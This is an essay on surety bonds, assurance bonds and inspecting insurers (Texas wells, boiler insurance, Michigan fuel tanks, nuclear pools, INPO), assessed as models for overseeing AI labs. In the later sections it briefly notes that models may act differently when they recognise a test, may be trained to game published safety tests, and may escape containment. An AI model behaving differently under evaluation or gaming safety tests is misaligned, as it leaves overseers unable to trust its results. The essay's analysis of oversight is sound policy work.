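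With these protections, sureties keep their losses low. American sureties' losses were 20.5% of premiums in the first nine months of 2025, according to the rating agency AM Best, cited in Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*. The figure for all American property and casualty insurance at mid-2025 was 70.9%, though that includes the cost of handling claims, according to the state regulators' association NAIC (2025).

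The surety therefore mainly wants to know whether the firm can meet its obligations and repay any loss. In construction, this is a fairly good guide to whether the firm will do the work, because contractors often abandon jobs when they run out of money. It is a much worse guide to an AI lab's safety, because a lab with plenty of money can still have a badly tested model.

### Texas makes every driller buy a bond

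The best study of a bonding requirement concerns oil and gas wells. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't pollute groundwater. A small firm could avoid the expense by going out of business and leaving the well to the state. Texas began requiring bonds in 1991, but firms with a clean record could pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" instead, and firms chose the fee in about three-quarters of licence renewals. In 2001 the legislature extended the bond requirement to all firms.

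*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to test Shavell's theory that firms with little to lose take too little care. Each producer had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered. During that year, some firms had to hold a bond while similar firms didn't yet, for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. Boomhower also compared them with producers in Louisiana, in case oil prices or another national change had affected both states.

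The bonds were small. Texas required $2 per foot of well, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells. An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), reports that the annual premium is usually 1% to 2.5% of the bond, but 10% to 15% or more for firms with weak finances or poor safety records. For a $25,000 bond, a firm charged the usual rate would pay $250 to $625 a year, while a riskier firm would pay at least $2,500 and might also have to give the surety collateral.

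That drove many firms out of the industry. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate went from 7.0% to 7.1%. By the 2015 estimate, the firms that left had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed. Other operators took over most of the departing firms' leases.

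Exiting firms had been abandoning about 16 wells a month, and after the rule they abandoned about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 22% to 24% per lease. A summary by the American Economic Association, *Risky business* (2019), notes that small drillers accounted for the improvement and large ones showed no meaningful change. Where Louisiana kept similar records, the comparison mostly supports the Texas results:

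| Change after the bonding rule | Texas data alone | Compared with Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry in the first year | up 6.6 points | up 7.5 points |
| Share of exiting firms that abandoned wells | down 4.7 points | down 4.6 points |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | down 66% | down 51% |

The results for exit and abandoned wells are the most convincing. Abandonment fell when exiting firms first had to have bonds, and the bonds were about the right size for the problem. Texas estimated that plugging cost $2 a foot, or $6,600 for a well of average depth, so a surety that guaranteed the work stood to lose a real and predictable sum.

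The fall in blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, is harder to attribute to the bonds. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, so it would be surprising if a $25,000 bond made much difference to that risk. Blowouts also fell in mid-2001, when the law passed, months before anyone had to comply. Drillers may have been improving their records to get lower premiums, but Boomhower accepts that something else could have contributed.

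Most of the safety improvement from the bonds came from firms changing their behaviour rather than from the worst operators leaving. In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by 16% among firms that stayed in business, compared with 19% overall. Boomhower thinks sureties pressed firms to operate safely, but the data contain no record of sureties' inspections. Premiums based on firms' past violations could have had the same effect without any inspections.

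For AI, the most important result is probably the lack of any effect on large firms, meaning those with revenue of more than about $1 million a year. These firms already had enough to lose, and their bonds cost them almost nothing.

### Bonded and unbonded building projects

Sureties often cite EY's *The economic value of surety bonds* (2025), which compares bonded and unbonded construction projects. It estimates that finishing a project after the contractor defaults costs 85% more if the project had no bond. Owners also reported that someone had vetted the contractor in 96% of bonded projects and 61% of unbonded ones. The Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA), the sureties' trade body, paid for the study, which relied on interviews with experts and a September 2021 survey of 100 owners and developers (SFAA, 2023).

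EY also says that unbonded projects may be up to ten times more likely to default, but it did not measure this. It ran its analysis with assumed ratios of 2.5, 5 and 10, and took the highest from CANCEA's *The Economic Value of Surety Bonding in Canada*, which compares insolvency rates for bonded and unbonded companies, not projects. A Canadian surety association commissioned that study, according to NASBP's *Canadian Study Verifies Surety Protection Has Economic Value* (2018). Sureties turn away weak contractors, so bonded firms would fail less often even if the bonds had no effect. EY acknowledges that its analysis doesn't account for this.

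*Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022) estimates the effect of bonding using the federal rule that construction contracts above a certain value need a bond. Contracts just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be much alike, so changes in the threshold help separate the effect of the bond from the quality of the firms that choose one. In contracts from 2005 to 2015, bonding reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After paying for the bonds, the government saved about 4% of its construction budget.

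These gains are useful but modest, and sureties may have achieved them mostly by choosing the right firms. Giuffrida and Rovigatti call their evidence on selection and monitoring only suggestive. Their earlier study of federal service contracts, *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (2018), found that bonding helped by changing which firms won the work. Such selection is of limited use for AI, because a government doesn't have a long list of labs to choose from.

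### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Bonding fails when the guarantor is the firm whose failure the bond is supposed to cover. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to provide security, before they start mining, for restoring the land. The law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, from companies that pass certain tests of financial strength.

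Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy that April. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds. Wyoming had told Alpha in May 2015 that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to find other security, but Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. The state then settled for a priority claim of $61 million against clean-up obligations of $411 million, or about 15%.

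The reorganised companies and the buyers of their mines later replaced the self-bonds with outside security, so the states avoided the worst outcome. Until then, the public had depended for months on promises from companies that couldn't pay their other debts. In *Fossil Fuel Risk Bonds*, a proposal from an environmental advocacy group, Talberth and Wysham count self-bonding among the arrangements that fail to protect public money.

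A surety would have had reason to act sooner. It could have demanded collateral while Alpha still had some, or refused to guarantee new mines. Wyoming had no comparable stake. By the time Alpha failed the financial test, outside cover was hard to get. The tests also treated each company separately, although falling demand for coal was weakening all of them at once. A regulator that let AI labs guarantee themselves based on their share value would run the same risk, since a serious AI accident could hurt every lab's finances within days.

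### Bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

Even a third-party bond protects the public only up to its limit, which regulators have often set far too low. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of what 13 states spent on plugging abandoned wells, found that the required bonds would not cover the average cost in 11 of them. In Texas, bonds covered only a sixth of clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). So the rule that Boomhower studied made drillers more careful but still left others to pay most of the clean-up costs.

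The Texas oil producers' association TIPRO (2023) replies that bonds were only supposed to pay part of the cost, with industry fees and taxes covering most of the rest. That keeps ordinary taxpayers from paying for everything, but the fund does little to reward care, because a driller who plugs every well pays into the same fund as one who plans to abandon them.

The rules for federal land are now stricter. An operator needs a bond of at least $500,000 to cover all its wells in a state, according to *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The previous edition (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025) gives a minimum of $150,000 for the wells on a single lease and an average clean-up cost of $71,000 per well. At that average, the lease minimum would pay for two wells and the statewide minimum for seven, even if the operator has hundreds. The Bureau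 of Land Management can ask for larger bonds from firms with a history of violations or unusually high expected costs.

Owners can also sell a well to someone less likely to pay for plugging it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises research on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% change hands in a typical year, and the less valuable ones tend to go to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produce are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that stayed with their owner. Some buyers can run an old well more cheaply, but others may be useful to the seller because they will go bankrupt before they pay to plug it. An AI lab could do something similar by moving a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary, unless the lab's bond stayed in force until the new owner posted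 a replacement.

### What would a lab promise?

Proposals for AI have focused on liability insurance and catastrophe bonds, so the terms of a lab's surety bond have to be inferred from bonds in other industries. Those terms depend largely on what the lab promises. It could promise to pay for the damage after a catastrophe, or to perform a definable duty, such as completing certain tests, reporting serious incidents within 15 days or keeping its models under a named security standard.

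Testing is the closest match to construction, because the parties can know beforehand what would count as a breach and roughly what it would cost to put right. Suppose a regulator requires a lab to complete a $5 million programme of tests before releasing a model, and the lab obtains a $10 million bond. Halfway through, the lab stops testing and releases the model. The regulator declares a default, and the surety investigates, pays an outside evaluator to finish the tests and bills the lab. For this to work, the lab would have to agree when it took out the bond to give the evaluator access to the model. The regulator would also need the power to suspend the release, because finishing the tests would not stop harm the model is already causing.

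A missed incident report is harder to cover with a bond, because nobody can go back and send it on time. The bond would have to set a fixed penalty, and NASBP says that sureties are wary of bonds that forfeit a fixed sum regardless of the actual loss. They might accept a modest penalty for breaking a clear reporting rule, but would be much less likely to accept one for failing to "take reasonable care", since they couldn't tell in advance what that required.

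Surety bonds are poorly suited to covering damages after a catastrophe. Sureties are reluctant to guarantee building work for more than about two years after completion, because they can't predict the contractor's finances further ahead. An AI model that anyone can download could do harm long after that. The amounts are also far too large. Liberty Mutual (2023), which calls itself the world's largest surety, gives its combined US Treasury listing as $2.6 billion. A surety's listing limits the size of any one federal bond it can write without sharing the risk. A $100 billion catastrophe would need a bond about 38 times as large. Big infrastructure projects can already strain the market. According to ENR's *Surety Guarantees*, some states have cut the required bond on very big projects to a quarter or a third of the cost so that enough firms can bid.

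The surety's right to repayment would also fail if a catastrophe exceeded the lab's assets, because the lab would be bankrupt. The surety would in effect be insuring the lab, so it would demand an insurer's premium or refuse to issue the bond.

A bond for a specific duty can also be triggered before anyone gets hurt. Sureties already have a contractual right to read a firm's books, and a lab's agreement with its surety could extend that right to test results, security logs and incident records. The surety would still need someone who could understand these records, because safety tests vary more between labs than accounts do between contractors.

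### Why a rich lab might get little scrutiny

For a large lab, even a well-defined duty may not lead to much checking. If S is the size of the bond, p the yearly chance of a valid claim and q the chance that the lab then can't repay the surety, the surety's expected loss is

S × p × q

An insurer has no right to repayment, so its expected loss is S × p. Suppose a $300 million bond has a 2% yearly chance of a claim, and a safety monitor could reduce that to 1.5%. The figures for q are invented.

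| Risk-bearer | Expected loss a year | Saving from the safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Surety for a rich lab (q = 5%) | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Surety for a weak lab (q = 80%) | $4.8m | $1.2m |
| Insurer, no deductible | $6m | $1.5m |

If the monitor cost $1 million a year, the insurer and the weak lab's surety would pay for it, but the rich lab's surety wouldn't. That surety could protect itself more cheaply by reading the lab's accounts every quarter and asking for collateral if they got worse. If the lab deposited $300 million in Treasury bills as collateral, the surety would have no money at risk and therefore no financial reason to ask about safety.

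This makes the surety's incentives strongest with firms that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, which is also the group for which bonding worked in Texas. A start-up with $20 million that adapts a powerful open model might not get a bond until it showed a surety that it had proper safeguards. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue would more likely get one on the strength of its balance sheet.

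The surety could be wrong about the balance sheet, though, because the lab would have to repay after the event that leads to the claim. A bad accident might bring lawsuits, drive away customers and cut off new investment. A surety that accounted for this would use a much higher q for damages than for a missed test. It would then have more reason to check the lab's safety, but also more reason to decline the bond.

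A regulator could require an independent safety assessment before any surety may issue a bond. That would help, but the assessor would be the one examining safety, and the surety would add little beyond a guarantee of payment. Alternatively, the regulator could forbid the surety from recovering the first $50 million of its losses from the lab. The surety would then have a financial stake in safety however rich the lab was, but this would create some moral hazard because that part of the bond would be insurance.

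When government officials and sureties share the job of vetting a company, each can come to rely on the other. Both vet contractors in federal contracting, and *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites*, a law review article, argues that this adds costs and leaves gaps in accountability. With AI labs, a regulator might assume that a bonded lab had passed a serious safety review when the surety had reviewed only its credit.

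### Assurance bonds: making the firm prove it is safe

In 1990, the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a different kind of bond for new activities whose environmental damage nobody could predict. Before starting, the firm would deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the *largest* damage it might do. The deposit would earn interest, and the firm would get it back, in whole or in part, as it showed that the damage had not happened or that the worst case was less serious than feared. If damage did occur, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensation.

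A firm can also post a bond with its own money, as in escrow, without using a surety. The deposit equals the worst-case damage, and the firm gets part of it back if it can show that the worst case is smaller. The main attraction is that uncertainty costs the firm money, so it has good reason to pay for research into its own risks and show the results to the regulator. Under an ordinary liability rule, it may prefer not to know about those risks. Suppose a lab has to deposit $1 billion that would have earned 5 percentage points more elsewhere, which costs it $50 million a year. If it can demonstrate that a new containment system limits the worst case to $600 million, it gets $400 million back and saves $20 million a year.

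A lab could also gain $20 million a year from evidence that only looked convincing. The regulator would need skilled evaluators to detect such evidence, and they are in short supply. The regulator might also be tempted to keep the money by never accepting that a model was safe.

The size of the deposit is an even bigger obstacle. Economists have objected since the early 1990s that firms can't afford to lock up enough money to cover the worst case, and AI is an extreme example. At the same 5 percentage points, a $100 billion deposit would cost a lab $5 billion a year even if it could raise the money, and most labs would have to stop. Costanza and Perrings might accept that result for an activity whose potential harm nobody can put a limit on, but a government that wanted the labs to continue would have to set the deposit well below the worst case, as Texas did with its wells.

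## Case histories: insurers that inspect

Sureties mainly study a firm's accounts, but some insurers send engineers to examine a customer's equipment and tell the customer what to fix. This work, which insurers call risk engineering, is the nearest existing model for the monitoring that proponents want at AI labs. There is plenty of evidence about what these engineers do, but much less about how many accidents they prevent.

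### What a risk engineer does

Suppose a company wants $100 million of fire cover for a warehouse. Before quoting a price, the insurer sends an engineer, who tests the water supply, checks whether the sprinklers suit the goods stored there, reads the maintenance records and asks staff what they would do in a fire. She finds that the company has switched from storing paper to storing plastics, which burn too hot for the sprinklers to control.

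The engineer's written report lists each problem and a remedy. In an invented example, she might estimate that a fire would cost $80 million today, and that spending $1 million on better sprinklers would cut the loss to $5 million. The insurer decides which recommendations are only advice and which are conditions of cover. It might give the company six months to install the sprinklers and set a higher deductible until then. The engineer comes back to check whether the company has done the work. If it hasn't, the insurer can raise the price, lower the limit or refuse to renew the policy.

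Boiler insurers can act faster, because standard American policies let the insurer's representative suspend cover immediately if they find a boiler in a dangerous condition. Many states also accept an insurer's inspection in place of their own, so an owner whose boiler fails may lose both the insurance and the legal right to run it.

A lab's insurer could follow the same routine. The insurer's engineers might try to get a model out of the environment meant to contain it, recommend a fix, give the lab 30 days and then try again.

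### Boilers and factories

Boiler inspection is older than boiler insurance. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916, traces it to a group of steam users in Manchester who organised inspections in 1855, the year after a disastrous explosion, but sold no insurance. An English company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. According to the company, now called HSB, the people behind it thought that insurance would encourage owners to accept inspections and would guarantee their quality, since the insurer would pay if its inspectors missed something.

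Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that in one February in the company's early years, inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers. They looked inside only 84 and tested 18 under water pressure. Fitch describes a much larger operation half a century later. About half of all boiler premiums went to inspection, so a factory that paid $40 a year got roughly $20 of inspection. In ten years inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, of which 184,240, or 11%, were dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 453 dangerously overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

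Correcting all those defects probably prevented some explosions. Fitch says that inspection reduced losses, and that an insurer that cut spending on it risked a disproportionate rise in claims. But he gives no figures for similar uninspected boilers. His closest comparison is with railway locomotives, most of which were uninsured and had an exceptionally bad record of explosions. Their record seemed to improve once a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, took control of how railways designed, built and inspected the boilers. Inspection may therefore have worked, but insurers didn't have to be the ones to provide it.

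Public rules also make it hard to credit insurers with the later decline in explosions. A boiler explosion and fire at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts adopted a legal code for boilers two years later, and American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915.

Factory insurance developed in a similar way. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked for a lower premium because he had made his mill harder to burn down. His insurer refused, so he and other mill owners founded a mutual insurer. Members had to accept inspections and got back whatever premium was left after the mutual paid for fires. This and similar mutuals grew into the company now called FM. It employs its own engineers and burns full-size stacks of goods at its research site to find out which sprinklers can stop the fire.

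After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, FM reported that customers who had followed all its hurricane advice lost about an eighth as much, on average, as those who hadn't. However, companies that follow every recommendation probably also have newer buildings and better managers, so the advice may explain only part of the difference.

The same problem affects any comparison between strict and lenient insurers. Suppose careful mills burn down once in 200 years and careless ones once in 50. An insurer that accepts only careful mills will have a quarter as many fires per mill as one that accepts only careless mills, even if its engineers prevent none. Allen's mutual appealed to owners who, like Allen, were already careful. A fair test would need something that pushed both careful and careless firms into private insurance.

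### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

One case comes from a change of policy in Michigan. Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring owners to prove they could pay for a leak, generally by having at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners typically paid such funds a flat $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty the tank was, and fuel taxes paid for the rest. Nearly every owner joined, because private insurance cost far more.

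By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses state records on about 236,000 tanks to compare what happened next in the two states.

| State | Cover after July 1995 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
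|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | down 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | down 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | down 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal law required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this larger drop prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

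That may be too generous, because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate of 2.56 was 27% lower, or about 2,000 fewer leaks over the eight years, which is still a large effect.

Most of the effect probably came from prices, with little need for inspectors. In 2004 Zurich charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year sooner, and bringing the work forward cost roughly $2,700. The state funds charged the same fee before and after a replacement, so their members did not have this reason to replace tanks early. Some private insurers also refused to cover the oldest bare-steel tanks.

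Michigan improved more than Illinois even though stations closed at about the same rate in both states. About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout. The rest came from stations that eventually closed, because Michigan's leakiest stations shut sooner.

Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance hid leaks to avoid higher premiums, though they can't rule it out. Inspectors visited 30% to 40% of tanks a year in both Michigan and Illinois, and checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day and could lose their insurance. A bigger weakness is that Michigan was the only state in the study that changed its system, and something else there might have changed at the same time. Nine other states had closed their funds by 2007, and Yin and colleagues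 hoped someone would repeat the test there.

A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), explains why insurance might work where other policies don't. Small firms without the assets to pay a fine can escape it, and they tend to ignore orders to manage their risks better. A premium is harder to escape because the owner has to pay it before anything goes wrong, as Texas's oil drillers did for their bonds.

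The Michigan result is the best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents, but it only partly applies to AI labs. It shows that insurance priced by risk leads to fewer accidents than insurance at a flat fee, but not that it leads to fewer than no insurance, which is where a lab that carries its own risk would start. Michigan's insurers could also base their prices on simple facts such as a tank's age, material and number of walls, whereas nobody has found similarly simple facts about an AI model that predict disasters as well.

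### The nuclear insurance pool

Nuclear plants resemble AI labs more closely than petrol stations do, since there are few of them and one accident could be ruinous. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up their insurance and capped their liability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains the current system. Each site buys $500 million of liability cover from the only seller, a pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

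If an accident at one plant did $5.5 billion of damage to the public, the pool would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme would cover the other $5 billion, paying $52.6 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors in another part of the country would owe $526 million for an accident it had nothing to do with. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as self-insurance by the industry.

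With 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $15.5 billion. If that isn't enough, each owner may have to pay another 5%, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress decides whether to provide anything beyond that. The Japanese government's estimates of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceed $100 billion, so even this unusually large scheme would leave victims or taxpayers to bear most of the losses from a disaster of that size.

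The pool has very few past accidents from which to calculate premiums. The underwriters rely mostly on judgement, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). They look at the reactor's type, size, containment and location, and charge more for a large reactor near a city. They also compare its operating record, including radioactive releases and regulatory performance, with those of other reactors, and raise or lower the premium accordingly. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

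Refunds also give operators a financial interest in each other's safety. The pool puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years, and returns part of it depending on the whole industry's claims, so a well-run plant gets a smaller refund if other plants have accidents. By 2018 the pool had returned $782 million.

The pool's engineers inspect plants to help set these premiums and to recommend improvements, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Their inspections supplement the government's, and the pool tries to avoid duplication. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains that the inspections concentrate on a plant's programmes and management. This is a useful precedent for AI, because Shavell thought insurers would struggle to observe care such as the training of nuclear operators. The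 pool tries to observe such training, but may not succeed.

### The operators' own insurer and their peer reviews

The pool covers harm to the public. For damage to the plant, the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover per site, to pay for making the reactor safe and cleaning up after an accident. The only insurer that provides it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* describes NEIL's specialised loss-prevention department, which uses staff and contract nuclear engineers.

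Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can also charge its members extra after heavy losses, which gives them a strong reason to want careless operators kept in check. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for a plant in South Texas set a premium of $4,785,000 and a possible extra charge of $47,850,000, ten times as much.

Nuclear insurers leave much of the inspection work to a separate body. According to Trout (2024), Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams to each plant to assess the staff's knowledge and performance, the condition of the equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of management. By 2010 it had completed more than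 1,200 of these reviews, an average of over 16 per plant, according to Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*.

INPO has no legal power to shut a plant. Much of its influence comes from an annual meeting where the chief executives of the power companies see how INPO has graded every company, from one (best) to five (worst). One of them said "We all want to be a one" and called the method "management by embarrassment". The method works only if the criticism stays private. At first INPO circulated its plant reports throughout the industry, and its reviewers wrote so tactfully that the reports lost much of their value. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive has said this makes discussions more candid.

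It may be hard for one inspection to inform both a lab and the public. Reviewers may soften their findings if they know that outsiders will read them, but if the findings stay private, the public has to trust the reviewers. An insurer could read the reports without publishing them, but a lab might still be less frank if it expected the insurer to raise its premium.

INPO could put pressure on an owner that resisted, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its reviewers found managers there unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they again found serious problems. INPO's president then wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, but another review still found many problems. An industry panel finally criticised the company's leaders so severely that the board pushed them into early retirement. Trout adds that INPO had taken the unusual step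 of sharing its warnings with the board and the NRC. The new managers made the changes, and safety improved.

Pressure from the NRC also contributed to this result. In 1987 the NRC had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty. With its plant idle and the regulator to satisfy, the owner had good reason to listen to its peers.

### Paying for someone else's accident

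If the operator in the $5.5 billion example owns a single reactor, it pays $52.6 million of the $5 billion second layer, about 1%. Owners pay the same amount for each of the other 94 reactors, whether they are careful or careless. This rule weakens the operator's reason to prevent its own accident, although the operator would also lose a reactor and a great deal of income. But it also gives the other owners a reason to watch the operator. Each would still rather let somebody else pay for the watching, like the twenty bond investors, but INPO solves this by charging all of them for one set of reviewers.

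In the opinion piece *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney argues that INPO exists because of this shared liability. He says Three Mile Island made operators realise that they were each other's insurers. He also thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

The amounts involved at the time make that explanation doubtful. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, and Congress didn't raise the figure to $63 million until 1988. Three Mile Island itself cost the pool about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million it then had available, so other operators owed nothing. One chief executive said that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Their more obvious fear was that one more accident would turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant.

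This matters for proposals to make AI labs share liability for each other's disasters. Shared liability may strengthen existing peer review, but the nuclear industry set up its system mainly because it feared being shut down, a much larger loss than an insurance bill. Taylor and Wolak point out that governments could credibly threaten to close nuclear plants because customers could get electricity from other sources. They contrast this with banking, which politicians considered too important to lose. AI labs might end up in either position.

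### Who made nuclear plants safer?

The American nuclear industry improved after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Unplanned shutdowns became less common, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. No American plant has had a comparable accident since.

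INPO's supporters give it much of the credit, and one power company chairman told Claims Journal that the involvement of chief executives was the key. But running time measures reliability as well as safety, and several other changes would have raised it even if INPO had done nothing. Taylor and Wolak list tighter oversight by the NRC and mergers that reduced the number of plant operators from 45 in 1995 to 25. Some states and new electricity markets also began to reward owners for running their reactors more.

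The insurers' own contribution is even harder to identify. The pool has little money for engineering, which suggests that the contribution is small. In 2017 it put $85.9 million of its $112.6 million in premiums into the reserve for claims and refunds, leaving $26.7 million for engineers, administration, brokers, taxes and profit. By comparison, the NRC had an annual budget of about $1 billion and some 4,000 employees when Taylor and Wolak wrote. Only the NRC could refuse a licence or order a reactor to shut, and its inspectors would have inspected reactors with or without insurance.

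The insurers have some inexpensive ways to influence reactor owners. NEIL can make INPO membership, which is otherwise voluntary, a condition of cover, and the pool can charge a poorly run plant more. Still, $1.1 million a year is a small expense for a reactor, so a modest surcharge is unlikely to change how its owner runs it.

Nobody has separated these effects in the way that Yin and colleagues did for fuel tanks, and it may be impossible because the industry's institutions work so closely together. Some observers think that the NRC leaves part of its job to INPO and adopts INPO's standards as its own. The two also jointly wrote the latest American report to the international nuclear safety convention, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026). Most likely, the regulator and the operators' peer reviews matter much more than the insurers, which mainly reinforce both.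 So the nuclear case supports adding insurers to a strong regulator, but it is no evidence that they could replace one.

### Insurers that pay for tests

An insurer can also reduce accidents by paying someone to test products before its customers use them. Fire insurers did this when electric light was new. In 1893 they sent an engineer, William Merrill, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year he used money from insurers to open a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). A builder or insurer could then look for the UL label on a lamp or fuse instead of testing each one.

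Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, so UL now has the same conflict of interest as other assessors paid by their clients. It still has a reputation to protect, because building codes, retailers and insurers call for its mark. But the change in funding suggests that insurers may start a testing body without remaining its independent funder.

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the results. They share the cost because safer cars also reduce rivals' claims, so no single insurer would have much reason to fund the tests alone. The institute has found that drivers of cars rated good in its frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. People who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully, which could explain part of the gap.

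Carmakers have sometimes designed cars to do well on a specific test. In 2012 the institute began a crash test in which a barrier struck only the driver's-side front corner, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The institute then added a passenger-side test. AI labs could similarly train a model to pass a published safety test without making it safer in other situations, so insurers who paid for AI tests would have to keep changing them.

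The institute can also buy a car from a dealer and test it without the manufacturer's help. Insurers could buy access to a lab's public models, but not to models that the lab was still testing or using only internally.

### Which conditions hold for AI labs

The successful insurers usually knew how things went wrong. They knew that steel rusts, scale builds up in boilers, and hot plastic overwhelms weak sprinklers. Some failures at labs are equally familiar, such as stolen passwords or a test computer mistakenly connected to the internet, and a risk engineer could look for these today. It is much less clear how a model comes to pursue a harmful aim, and an engineer who doesn't know the cause of a failure can't recommend a reliable fix.

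The boilers that insurers inspected also changed little between visits. A boiler that passes in March is probably still sound in April, and it behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI lab may replace its best model within months, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Annual visits would be too rare, so the insurer would need to be told about each important change and have engineers ready to examine it. HSB has more than 1,200 engineers and inspectors, while people who can evaluate the most capable models are much scarcer.

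Repeated losses taught boiler, fire and tank insurers which precautions were worth paying for. AI labs have no record of catastrophes, but neither do American nuclear plants, whose insurers rely instead on engineering judgement and records of smaller faults. A lab's insurer could do something similar if labs had to report their near misses, although it would have to guess how closely a minor escape from a test environment resembles a major one.

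The last condition these cases share is a concentrated insurance market, which labs could meet more easily than the other conditions. American reactors have one liability pool and one mutual for property damage, so neither risks losing customers to a more lenient rival. There are so few labs that a single mutual could plausibly insure them all. But the law required tank owners and nuclear operators to have cover, so they couldn't refuse it when they disliked the terms.

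## Case histories: insurers that did little to monitor

Insurers that cover company directors or computer networks also lose money when their customers are careless, but they have rarely inspected those customers closely. Unlike the nuclear pool, they compete for business, and a customer who dislikes one insurer's questions can usually go to another.

### Directors and officers

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company, for example for hiding bad news until the share price collapsed. Nearly every American public company buys it, and nearly all shareholder lawsuits settle for less than the policy limit. The insurer pays for much of the harm that bad managers do, so it has a clear reason to watch for them.

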